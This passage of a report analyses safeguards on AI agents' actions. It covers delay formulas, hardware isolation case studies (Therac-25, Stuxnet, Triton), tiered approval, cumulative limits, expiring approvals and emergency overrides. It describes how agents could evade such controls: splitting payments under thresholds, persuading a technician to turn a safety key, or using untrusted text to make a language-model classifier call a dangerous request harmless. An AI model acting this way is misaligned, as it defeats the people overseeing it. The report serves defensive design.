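p × H × (1 − d + d × e^(−T/τ)) + (1 − p) × c × T.

The first part is the loss from harmful actions that nobody stops, and the second is the cost of holding up good ones. Another hour always adds (1 − p) × c to the second part. At first it also prevents a lot of harm, but the benefit shrinks because people have already caught many of the actions they were going to catch. The rate at which waiting prevents harm after T hours is

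(p × H × d / τ) × e^(−T/τ).

The best wait ends when this rate has fallen to (1 − p) × c. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

T = τ × ln(pHd / ((1 − p)cτ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose one approved action in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $1 million. People could detect 80% of such actions, in two hours on average, and waiting costs $50 an hour. Then pHd is $800 and (1 − p)cτ is $99.90, so the best wait is T = 2 × ln(8.01) ≈ 4.2 hours. Without a wait, the expected cost is $1,000 per action. With the best wait, it is about $508, with $300 from harm not caught in time and $208 from delay.

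The wait only needs to be roughly the right length. A two-hour wait would cost $594 and an eight-hour wait $614, both much less than not waiting. A 48-hour wait would cost about $2,600, because the extra hours prevent almost no further harm and each adds $50. In this example, any wait longer than about 16 hours is worse than none.

| Change to the example | Best wait | Saving per action compared with no wait |
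|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 hours | $492 |
| The harm is $10 million | 8.8 hours | $7,462 |
| Waiting costs $1 an hour and detection takes 12 hours on average | 50 hours | $738 |
| People could detect only 10% of harmful actions | A few seconds | Almost nothing |
| One action in 10,000 is harmful | No wait | None |
| Waiting costs $500 an hour | No wait | None |

If the harm increases tenfold, the best wait only roughly doubles. When delay does little harm and detection is slow, the best wait is close to Railway's 48 hours, so that window looks sensible for deletions. The row with one harmful action in 10,000 shows how approval and delay can substitute for each other. If approvers catch enough bad requests, waiting afterwards may cause more harm than it prevents.

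Waiting isn't worthwhile if its cost during the average detection time is at least as large as the harm that detection could prevent, or pHd ≤ (1 − p)cτ. Slower detection can therefore shorten the best wait. In the original example, the best wait peaks at about 5.9 hours, when detection also takes 5.9 hours on average. If detection takes more than 16 hours on average, the company should act immediately or find a faster way to check.

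For an emergency repair, c can be very large. If a fault is costing $10,000 an hour and the other figures stay the same, waiting makes sense only if a faulty repair could cause more than about $25 million in harm. But hurried repairs go wrong more often than routine actions. If one in 20 does serious damage, waiting is worthwhile once that damage exceeds about $475,000. Supporters of speed are right that leaving a fault alone is costly, but they can easily underestimate p.

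The formula assumes that people keep watching throughout the wait, which is rarely true overnight. A four-hour wait that begins at midnight may end before anyone starts work, so a company should count only the hours when somebody is on duty. An attacker can also choose to start the wait at night, and can disguise the action to make d smaller. The formula also assumes that people cancel every harmful action they detect and never cancel a good one. It treats p and H as fixed, although a deletion may become more dangerous if someone starts using the volume during the wait.

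It also assumes that every hour of delay does the same harm. That is a fair approximation for a postponed software change, but not for missile defence, where waiting ten seconds may do no harm and waiting twenty may mean losing the ship. Such a deadline limits how much checking is possible, though automatic checks may be fast enough when human review is not.

Britain's rules on bank payments show a way to reduce the harm from waiting. They let banks delay suspicious payments, but don't let them hold every payment as a precaution. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days while it contacts the customer or the police. Previously, it generally had to complete or refuse the payment by the end of the next business day.

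The formula supports this restriction. Suppose a £5,000 payment has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a scam, the bank could discover half of such scams, discovery takes six hours on average and waiting costs an honest customer £1 an hour. The best wait is then zero, but it rises to about 28 hours if warning signs raise the probability of a scam to 20%. It is hard to tell from national totals whether the rule has reduced fraud, because British banks also had to start reimbursing many scam victims that same month, which gave them another strong reason to stop scams. More useful measures would be the share of held payments that turn out to be fraudulent and the harm to honest customers whose rent or house purchase was late.

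### Human involvement in military decisions

The dispute over speed has reached diplomacy between the United States and China. On 20 November 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Reuters quotes him describing the agreement at one point as covering "any military decisions" made by the technology, but at others as covering only "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation".

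Those versions would have very different effects on missile defence. If a person must take part in every decision, a ship's gun could not fire automatically unless switching it on counted as taking part. If the rule covers only major operations, the gun could probably keep its automatic mode, but an AI could not start a bombing campaign by itself. The narrower version is easier to justify, because people planning a campaign usually have time to think and a mistake could start a war. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

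Bessent also did not say what a person must do to count as involved. An officer who approved an AI's target list in two seconds might fit his description. His remarks included no minimum review time, no required number of approvers, and no way for one country to check the other's conduct. He made them in a CNBC interview, which does not bind either government.

The governments had put more modest plans in writing two months earlier, after Xi's visit to Washington. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. China also said in its statement that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. These arrangements could help one government find out whether an attack by the other's AI was a mistake, but they would be of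 little use if the attacked side's automatic systems had already fired back.

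## Whether hardware separation lasts in use

Hardware isolation can only help while the limit is in place, separate and switched on. Three well-documented cases from before today's AI agents show how hard it is to keep a limit that way through years of cost-cutting, maintenance and upgrades.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays takes a much stronger electron beam, and a turntable has to put the right equipment in the beam's path for each treatment. The strong beam is very dangerous if the turntable is in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such errors. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25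 and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and some of the patients died.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the Therac-25 deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the effects, so nobody was hurt and nobody noticed the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. A working interlock can therefore hide the faults it guards against and seem unnecessary. Leveson and Turner mention expense and misplaced faith in software as reasons companies drop interlocks, but they don't say which of these influenced AECL.

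AECL left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the machine. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. When clinics reported suspected overdoses in early 1986, the company replied that an overdose was impossible. During an overdose, the beam was so strong that it overwhelmed the machine's own radiation monitors, which showed a low dose.

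A consultant to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, and a Canadian regulator asked for more hardware interlocks that November. Four of the six overdoses happened after that. In February 1987, at the request of American and Canadian regulators, AECL advised clinics to stop routine use, advice that stood until August. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong. According to Leveson and Turner, an FDA official wrote that the agency couldn't be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

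### Stuxnet

Iran relied on an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, to keep outsiders from sending commands to the centrifuges that enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010, got in anyway. It could travel on memory sticks and on the computers of trusted contractors, who later carried it to other customers' sites. Van Dine (2017) argues in *After Stuxnet* that overreliance on the air gap created a false sense of security. SecurityWeek mentions unconfirmed reports that Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer to plant the malware.

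Natanz also had a protection system, which isolated any centrifuge that ran into trouble and released excess pressure. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found that an early version of Stuxnet took over this system. While it interfered with the pressure, the operators' screens showed recorded readings from normal operation, much as a false display later deceived Bybit's signers. A later version left the protection system alone and changed the centrifuges' speed. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the change, which the malware couldn't hide, if they had taken off their protective headsets.

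It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright, Brannan and Walrond thought Stuxnet could have been the cause (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010). Van Dine states as fact that it was. Langner is more careful, because these centrifuges often broke anyway and nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

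Iran responded by shutting down groups of centrifuges for months, which limited the damage but also halted their work. Elsewhere, companies put more emphasis on air gaps, antivirus software and security patches. Langner thinks they failed to understand the attack. An air gap blocks signals, but the plant behind it still needs new software and visits from engineers.

### Triton

Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia, relied on safety controllers to shut equipment down in an emergency. In 2017, intruders reached these controllers from the company's office network and installed malware that could have disabled them.

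Each controller had a physical key switch that blocked changes to the controller's program in the "run" position and allowed them in the "program" position. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the key was in the "program" position while the plant was operating. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers left in that position, so the switch apparently protected the others.

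The safety system still shut the plant down, partly by luck. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which caused an anomaly that several controllers detected. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) adds that a check comparing the program on the controllers' redundant processors had failed. More careful intruders might not have triggered this warning.

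Petro Rabigh had received an earlier warning in June, when the malware accidentally tripped one controller and stopped operations for a week. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. The second shutdown, in August, lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems low for a company that sells about $25 million worth of products a day, according to E&E News.

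Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that older versions were still in use. The FBI recommends separate networks for safety systems, locked cabinets, regular audits of the keys and an alarm whenever a key is in the "program" position. The alarm is particularly useful because it alerts staff when someone forgets to turn the key back. But Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes flaws in add-on network modules that attackers could exploit even with the key in "run".

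### How separation wears away

People usually weaken hardware separation for sensible reasons. Running the safety system and the ordinary controls on one network saves money on wiring and support, and lets operators see everything on the same screens. Some plants also share sensors between the two systems. In the earlier tank example, sharing sensors increased overflows from one a century to one every nine years.

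Other connections appear after construction. A manager may want the safety controller's data for a business report, so someone links the controller to the wider plant network. Dragos notes that operators may not know about all such links.

Maintenance requires a way through the barrier, and that way can stay open, as with the key at Petro Rabigh. Dragos also describes built-in accounts that let engineers into many safety controllers in an emergency. Anyone who discovers these accounts can use them, and Schneider removed them from its newer models.

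Hardware safeguards can also come to depend on the software they were supposed to be independent of. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. The same may happen with AI. CISA and its partners report that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks that include keeping equipment in a known safe state. If such a model helps decide when to shut the equipment down, the safeguard is no longer independent of AI.

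An operator can treat lost separation as a hidden fault, like a stuck valve, that only testing reveals. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone adds a connection or leaves a bypass in place. After 20 years without an inspection, the chance that the separation is still intact is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If staff inspect every year and reverse any such changes, the average chance that the separation is broken is about 2.5%, using the λ × T / 2 formula (0.05 × 1 / 2). The inspection has to cover the actual cables, accounts and key positions, since drawings show only what the designers intended.

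### Harm that stays within the limits

Even an intact barrier restricts only what it measures. If an interlock keeps a steel vessel between 20°C and 200°C, an AI could still heat and cool it every hour within that range until the metal cracked from fatigue. Digital limits have the same weakness. The security module with a $10,000 daily limit would let an agent send a fraudster $9,900 every day, or over $1 million in 15 weeks.

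The later version of Stuxnet is the closest, though imperfect, real example among these cases. The drives accepted the abnormal speeds it set, and the protection system monitored vibration and pressure. The protection system could isolate each centrifuge that broke, but not prevent the next one from breaking. Langner believes that the attackers could have caused a catastrophe but "chose continuous periodical choking instead", to shorten the machines' lives and confuse the engineers. Iran had designed the system to keep the plant running through frequent breakdowns, so a few more would not have looked strange.

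Engineers can add limits on how fast a temperature changes, how many cycles a vessel goes through in a day or the order in which valves open, but someone has to think of each harm in advance. Each limit also makes the device more complicated, and a device that tracks long sequences is likely to be a computer, with the same weaknesses as the controllers at Petro Rabigh.

### What a safety rating measures

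Famous failures are a poor guide to how often safety systems fail. When a safety system prevents an overflow, the plant records a shutdown and hardly anyone outside hears of it. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing both how often the system failed and how often it was needed.

Two international standards define the four safety integrity levels (SILs), which rate the reliability of safety systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the approach to process plants such as refineries. If a safety function has to act no more than once a year, its level depends on the chance that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, its level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

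| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10^-5 to 10^-6 | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-6 to 10^-7 | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-8 | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-9 | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

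The rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. If the sensor fails 0.3% of the time, the controller 0.01% and the valve 0.6%, the function fails about 0.91% of the time, which is just within the range for SIL 2. A perfect controller would lower this only to 0.90%.

Operators use the plant's records, including near misses, to estimate how often it needs the function, or a hazard analysis if the plant is new. Failure rates come from tests and manufacturers' data. Suppose a company tests 50 valves every year for four years and finds four stuck. That is four failures in 200 valve-years, or λ = 0.02, the rate used earlier to calculate the 1% chance of finding a valve stuck. But with so few failures, the true chance could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.6%, so the records are consistent with both SIL 1 and SIL 2.

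The higher levels are almost impossible to confirm by experience. To be 95% confident that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, an operator would need about 3,000 consecutive demands without a failure, which would take about 3,000 years at one demand a year. Engineers therefore calculate the rating from the parts, and the result depends on what they include. AECL's estimate of one in 100 billion shows how badly wrong such a calculation can be, and Leveson and Turner warn that these analyses leave out whatever is hard to quantify.

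An AI can also undermine the assumptions behind a rating. If it triggers the safety system ten times a year, as in the earlier example, the safety function no longer counts as one that rarely has to act, and engineers have to reassess it by the hourly measure.

The numbers in the table cover accidental failures, not attacks. Each controller at Petro Rabigh used three processors that voted, so a random fault in one could not cause a wrong decision. Voting does not protect against an attacker who changes the program on all three, because all three then vote wrongly. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required a separate assessment of security risks, but a high SIL is not evidence that a system would pass it.

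### False alarms, slow updates and lost repairs

A safety system makes a false refusal when it shuts a plant down for no good reason, and avoiding false refusals can make it more likely to miss real danger. In the table below, each sensor independently misses 1% of dangerous levels, raises a false alarm once every ten years and takes a day to repair.

| Sensors that trigger a shutdown | Dangerous levels missed | Average time between false shutdowns |
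|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 1% | 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 5 years |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | About 6,000 years |

The third sensor nearly eliminates false shutdowns, because two sensors would have to raise false alarms within a day of each other. But the estimate of one false shutdown every 6,000 years is too optimistic. If one false alarm in 20 came from something that affected all three sensors, such as a calibration mistake, a false shutdown would happen about every 200 years.

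False shutdowns are also dangerous, because restarting a large plant puts equipment through unusual conditions. E&E News compares the worst that could have happened at Petro Rabigh with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and happened while staff were restarting a unit. False alarms also lead people to dismiss real ones. The engineers who examined the June shutdown at Petro Rabigh treated a genuine warning as a faulty device.

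Separation also slows down changes. If a plant puts its safety controllers behind a strict firewall, an engineer has to go to the safety workstation in person to change their program. Dragos considers this tolerable, since these programs should change much less often than ordinary controls. Urgent repairs are a bigger problem. Many plants let engineers connect from their office computers, and without that access the operator may have to wait for someone to travel. If a fault costs $10,000 an hour and the engineer lives three hours away, each trip adds $30,000. That may still be better than leaving intruders a permanent route to the safety system.

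Shutting down a medical device can harm the patients who need it. For about six months, regulators advised clinics to stop routine use of the Therac-25, although the machines were also treating cancer successfully. The FDA let clinics continue where a patient's need outweighed the risk. Leveson and Turner see no simple way to decide when a regulator should forbid a device that also saves lives. AECL could have avoided the dilemma by including the interlocks from the start.

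### AI agents at the controls

There is still little evidence about AI agents operating physical equipment, and it comes mostly from experiments. Examples include Pogorelec's rebooting agent and the laboratory tests Townsend reported, in which agents moved equipment within minutes.

The laboratory tests weaken a reassuring argument that Dragos made in 2017, after Triton. Dragos argued that causing physical damage through a safety system would be difficult because an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the particular plant, great skill and a long time to prepare. The intruders at Petro Rabigh had been in the company's network for at least 90 days before the August shutdown. If agents can learn how an unfamiliar plant works much faster than people can, safety systems will have to rely less on obscurity.

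A company's own agent may not need to break in. One that optimises production, for example, already has a connection to the plant, information about its layout and a legitimate reason to send commands. CISA and its partners list bypassed safety processes among the risks of using AI in plants. They also warn that false alarms from AI could cause needless shutdowns and distract operators, who may then make mistakes.

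Such an agent could also ask a technician to open the barrier, for example by reporting that the safety controllers need an update and asking for the key to be turned to "program". The hardware is then only as reliable as the technician's judgement of that request. If the switch returned to "run" by itself after an hour, the barrier would be open for less time, but the agent's changes during that hour would still be unrestricted by the switch.

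## Choosing and combining the safeguards for a given action

A company can't practically require three approvers, a two-day wait and a hardware limit for everything an agent does, so it has to decide which actions need which safeguards. Most published advice is to sort actions into tiers.

### The case for tiers

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends that customers who build agents use three tiers of oversight. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk actions while notifying an operator, and needs a person's approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. AWS advises customers to enforce the tiers at a gateway outside the agent.

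Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. They also stress that a check has to come just before the change that matters. Reviewing an agent's code before merging it into the main project is too late if the agent's tests have already exposed a password. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Only 6 made clear where the checks came, and only 2 clearly described how to recover from a mistake. One person did most of the rating. The systems may also have undocumented controls, so these results are evidence of poor documentation more than of missing safeguards.

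Tiered safeguards are practical because few actions need the strictest tier. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Some of those were emails to customers, which are rarely high-impact. But Anthropic had Claude judge each call separately, so a large action made up of many small ones would not have shown up.

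### Whether the tiers are guesswork

The tiers may be less precise than they look, because AWS's own advice is inconsistent. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* calls for one reviewer even for low-risk changes, but under the other AWS page an agent could make those changes alone if they were reversible.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar disagreement when they compared their reversibility classes with the hints that toolmakers attach to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The two methods gave different classes for 118 of 481 tools. For 61 of these, the choice of method determined whether an agent would need approval. Under the hints, an agent could have run 20 tools without the approval that the researchers' classes required, but would have needed approval for 41 that it could have run freely under those classes. The researchers' labels were drafts,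 so nobody knows which method was right more often.

Adding tiers doesn't necessarily help. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that having few tiers blocks safe actions, while having very many makes them hard to maintain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a system could learn the thresholds from what its user usually approves. That may be fine for web searches, but Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, so a system that learned from them might soon almost never ask for approval.

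The sceptic is right that these are guesses, but a rough guess is often good enough. In the first cost example, where one request in 10,000 was harmful, the safeguard pays for itself if a harmful action would cost more than about $28,000. A company that isn't sure whether losing its main database would cost $300,000 or $3 million should use the safeguard either way. The guess about frequency is a bigger problem. If only one request in a million is harmful, the break-even loss rises to about $2.8 million, and few companies have enough experience with agents to know which rate is closer to their own.

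For the worst actions, a company doesn't have to estimate the frequency. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends sorting agents by how long they act between human checks, how recoverable their mistakes are and how much they can reach. If a harm is irreversible and larger than the organisation is willing to bear, detecting it afterwards isn't enough. The agent must either lack the permission or hand the action to a separate system that contains no AI agent and has its own authorisation.

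AWS also advises against letting a language model assign the tier if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could use that text to make the model classify a dangerous request as harmless. Fixed rules are cruder, but they can't be manipulated this way.

### Splitting a large action into small ones

Suppose payments above $10,000 need two approvals. An agent can then send $90,000 without approval by making ten payments of $9,000. It could do this without intending to evade the rule, because it has learned that small payments go through faster. A threshold on deletions has the same weakness if an agent can empty a database one table at a time.

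The remedy is to limit the total as well as each action. The enforcement point might allow unapproved payments totaling up to $25,000 in any seven days and send anything beyond that to the approvers. The seven-day window should roll continuously, because an agent could get around a limit that resets at midnight by paying just before and just after. The total should also cover all recipients and all of the company's agents, so that an agent can't avoid the limit by splitting payments among them.

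A cumulative limit slows the loss but doesn't stop it. If the company checks its accounts every 30 days, a thief could take $25,000 on each of days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29, for a total of $125,000. The company should therefore set the limit according to how quickly it would notice the theft.

Harm is harder to add up when it isn't financial. *POLAR* (2026) tries to do so by searching for steps that would reverse a whole sequence of tool calls. A step that nothing can reverse scores zero, and a step that someone can compensate for scores lower the more is lost in doing so. POLAR then reports the cumulative loss and a verdict on whether to block the sequence. Someone must describe in advance how each tool's effects can be undone, so the disagreements about classes affect this method too.

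### Flooding the approvers

Cumulative limits send more requests to people, which can overload them. An approver who spends 33 seconds on each request, as people did with the clearest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, needs 55 minutes to review 100 requests from an agent. The approver will probably start clicking without reading, as Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done.

A company can filter out forbidden requests automatically before anyone sees them, and AWS suggests monitoring the length of the queue. Capping the number of requests each agent can have open would also help. With a cap of three, the enforcement point would reject an agent's fourth open request instead of adding it to the queue. Each agent needs its own cap, because one faulty agent could use up a shared cap and block the other agents' requests.

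Tired approvers may also look for a way to stop the prompts. AWS allows standing approvals, which let later matching requests through, but says each should cover a specific command or resource and be easy to revoke. It warns against approving every future operation of a given type. Shi and DiFranzo call the general problem "autonomy creep", in which an agent's authority grows through defaults and remembered permissions without anyone deciding that it should.

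### Approvals that expire during the wait

Each signature in EP-QUORUM has an expiry time. If signatures expire after an hour and the action has to wait two days, the approvals will expire before the action can run. Schrock also ties each signature to one version of the approval policy, so even a minor edit to the policy during the wait could invalidate every pending approval.

Making approvals last forever would be much worse. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) shows how this helped thieves rob Drift after they tricked two council members into signing transactions that never expired. Approvals were tied to the council's current membership, so when Drift replaced a member on 27 March, the signatures collected so far were cancelled. But by 30 March, the thieves seem to have had two valid approvals again. BlockSec suggests that the replacement may even have helped them, because signers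 expect administrative requests at such times.

A better solution is to use the approvals to start the wait. Once enough people have signed, the enforcement point marks their approvals as used and schedules the action with its own start and expiry times. At the end of the wait, the enforcement point checks that the evidence still holds and that nobody has cancelled the action. The signatures can then expire within the hour without affecting the scheduled action.

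Companies that want a delay between approval and execution may have to build it themselves. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes a service that runs the requested operation automatically as soon as enough people approve. Requests expire after 24 hours, and silence counts as rejection. That is a safe default, but a request made on Friday evening will expire before anyone returns to work on Monday.

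### Changing the rules

Drift's council could change the platform's rules as easily as its administrator. After taking over, the thieves loosened the withdrawal limits and then removed about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes. The limits might have contained the theft if loosening them had been as hard as withdrawing that much money should have been.

An action is only as well protected as the easiest way to change its safeguards. If a large payment needs three approvals and a two-day wait, but one administrator can raise the definition of "large", a thief can bypass both safeguards through that administrator. Loosening a rule should therefore require at least the strictest safeguard on any action the rule governs.

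Some systems already do much of this. Once an AWS approval team is active, any change to its members or threshold needs the team's approval. OpenZeppelin's timelock contract is its own administrator by default, so role changes have to wait like any other operation. According to the technology consultancy Classmethod (2026), the data company Snowflake's approval system also protects sign-in settings, because an attacker who changed them could decide who counts as an approver. The same protection should cover the table that assigns actions to tiers and the process for updating the enforcement point's software.

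A team that uses threshold approval can lock itself out. If three members of a 3-of-5 team leave the company without being replaced, the two who remain can't approve new members. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests that show which approvers still respond, and AWS recommends running them every 90 days.

### Making stopping easier than starting

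Tightening a rule usually needs less protection than loosening it. Guillotine's administrators and Compound's guardian both work on this principle. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers names on the Ethereum blockchain, has a purer example. Its users vote on how to spend its treasury, but turnout is low, so an attacker might be able to buy enough votes to take the money. ENS therefore created a council of eight members, any four of whom could cancel a malicious proposal. The council can't propose or change anything, so corrupting it would not get an attacker any money.

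*Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, katherine.eth's proposal to elect a successor council in 2026, called for a higher threshold of five of the eight members and a way to remove members who exceeded their mandate. The effect of requiring a fifth vote depends on how much time members have to respond. If each member has a 60% chance of responding within an hour, at least four will respond 83% of the time, but at least five will respond only 59% of the time. If each has a 95% chance of responding within two days, either number will respond more than 99.9% of the time. A long wait before execution therefore makes it safer to require more members to agree to cancel.

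The power to stop an action can also do harm. Documentation hosted by Scarbs, a registry of blockchain code, warns that extra cancellers can block proposals that voters have approved. One hostile canceller could do this repeatedly. A company could let any one person pause an action for 24 hours, but require three people to extend the pause or cancel the action. It could also limit how often each person can pause the same action. An employee who sees something alarming could then act without waiting for colleagues, and a mistaken pause would delay the action by a day.

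Pausing an agent works only when stopping is safe and leaves the system recoverable. An agent halfway through moving a database between servers may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. Someone has to decide beforehand where in the task a pause can take effect.

### Emergency overrides

In April 2026, thieves who had stolen from KelpDAO, a blockchain project, were holding some of the money on the Arbitrum blockchain. Arbitrum's 12-member Security Council can act immediately if nine members agree. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council froze 30,765 units of the currency ether by briefly replacing part of Arbitrum's core software, moving the money without its holder's consent, and then restoring the original software. Releasing the money required a further decision through Arbitrum's ordinary governance.

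Most users who replied to the announcement approved, but several were uneasy because a council that can move a thief's money this way can also move anyone else's. They asked for written criteria, limits on what the council could do and an end date for the power. The Arbitrum DAO's documentation already restricted such actions to "a true security emergency", such as a critical flaw threatening one of its blockchains, and required a full report afterwards. It is debatable whether a theft from another project qualifies. The freeze was probably the right decision, but it made a broader use of the power easier to justify next time.

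An emergency override needs clear answers to four questions before anyone uses it.

The agent must not be able to use the override, so the override should require something the agent can't supply, such as a physical key. The number of people required should depend on how many can be reached when emergencies happen. If each of Arbitrum's 12 members can be reached 90% of the time, at least nine are available 97% of the time. If each can be reached only 70% of the time at night, at least nine are available only 49% of the time.

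**What it may do.** It should be able to freeze, disconnect or move equipment to a safe state, but leave anything permanent to the ordinary process. Arbitrum's council followed this rule when it handled the money, although it had the technical power to do much more.

**How it expires.** Each use should lapse unless the ordinary process confirms it, and the power itself should need renewal. ENS gave its first council two years. ENS later noted that the original contract had no way to extend that period, so renewal meant installing a new contract before 24 July 2026. According to The Defiant, the founder blocked one renewal, and a month of argument followed over who should hold the veto. ENS (2026) announced on 20 July, four days before the deadline, that voters had approved the new council. The new contract allows extensions, which must pass through the time lock. An expiry date makes people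 reconsider a power, but it can leave them without protection if they can't agree in time.

Overrides are faster than the ordinary route, so people under pressure will prefer them, and they could become the normal route. Suppose the ordinary route lets through 0.25% of bad requests and the override lets through 5%. If a tenth of all requests go through the override, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.725%, nearly three times the ordinary rate. An attacker who can choose the override has a 5% chance of getting a bad request through.

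People tend to choose the faster route as they get used to an agent. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they were still paying attention. But for a high-impact action, an interruption may come too late. A company should count its overrides, review each one and treat frequent use as a sign that the ordinary route is too slow. Fixing that route will usually work better than reprimanding the people who avoid it.

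### When refusing is dangerous

Schrock calls failing closed "the only safe default" for an approval system. That is correct for deciding whether people have approved an action, because a missing signature should never count as approval, but it doesn't determine what the equipment should do next.

A hospital ventilator that takes its settings from an AI should reject the AI's new settings if the approval service breaks down, but it must keep pumping air. Holding the last setting is safe only until the patient's condition changes, so the ventilator also needs an alarm and manual controls that work without the approval service.

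An electricity grid gives people even less time. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so if a large power station fails, batteries and other generators have to make up the difference almost immediately. If a battery needed approval to discharge and the approver couldn't be reached, one failure could become a blackout. People should instead approve the range within which the battery may respond automatically, and any change to that range. Individual responses then need no approval, so a broken approval service can't block them.

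Simple arithmetic gives a first idea of which way a system should fail. If refusing a good command costs C and accepting a harmful one costs L, accepting commands while the check is broken is better only if the share of harmful commands is below

C / (C + L).

If a harmful command would do ten times as much damage as a wrong refusal, accepting unchecked commands is justified only when fewer than 1 in 11 of them (about 9%) are harmful. Ordinary commands would easily meet this condition. But an attacker who knows that the system accepts everything when the check is broken will break the check first, and then most commands may be harmful. Even equipment that has to keep running should therefore accept only a narrow range of commands when it can't check them, with the limits built into hardware where possible.

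### Three worked examples

The figures below are illustrative, and a company would need to replace them with its own. They assume that each approver lets through 24.2% of bad requests, the best rate in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Real approvers could do better or worse.

| | Deleting a production database | Sending a $2.4 million payment | Opening a valve that releases water into a river |
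|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Two people, both of whom must agree | Three people, all of whom must agree, plus a call to the supplier | None for small openings, two people for larger ones |
| Delay | Two working days | None for a familiar account, six hours for changed bank details | None for small openings, ten minutes for larger ones |
| Hardware limit | A backup on a disk that a person has to plug in | A security module that signs at most $3 million in any seven days | A mechanical stop, separate sensors and a daily limit on volume |
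| Added time | Two working days before the space is free | One or two hours, or about a day with changed details | None for small openings, about half an hour for larger ones |
| Main remaining failure | Data that nobody needs until much later | A dishonest supplier | Pollution that the sensors don't measure |
| Emergency route | One engineer disconnects the database | Five of eight approvers waive the wait | One operator opens the valve by hand |

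Suppose one database deletion request in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong deletion would cost $1 million and keeping the data costs $1 an hour. Two independent approvers who each miss 24.2% of wrong requests would both miss about 6% of them (0.242² ≈ 0.06). One approver should check the live system directly, so that a misleading request doesn't fool both.

After approval, the hosting service disconnects the database but keeps its contents. Suppose people would notice 90% of wrong deletions, after six working hours on average. The delay formula then gives a best wait of about 13 working hours, so two eight-hour days are about right. After those two days, 16% of the wrongly approved deletions would still be unnoticed, and about 1% of all wrong requests would destroy data. Multiplying the rate of wrong approvals by the rate of unnoticed deletions is reasonable here because the safeguards rely on different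 evidence. Approvers read the request, while people catch errors during the wait by noticing programs that have stopped working.

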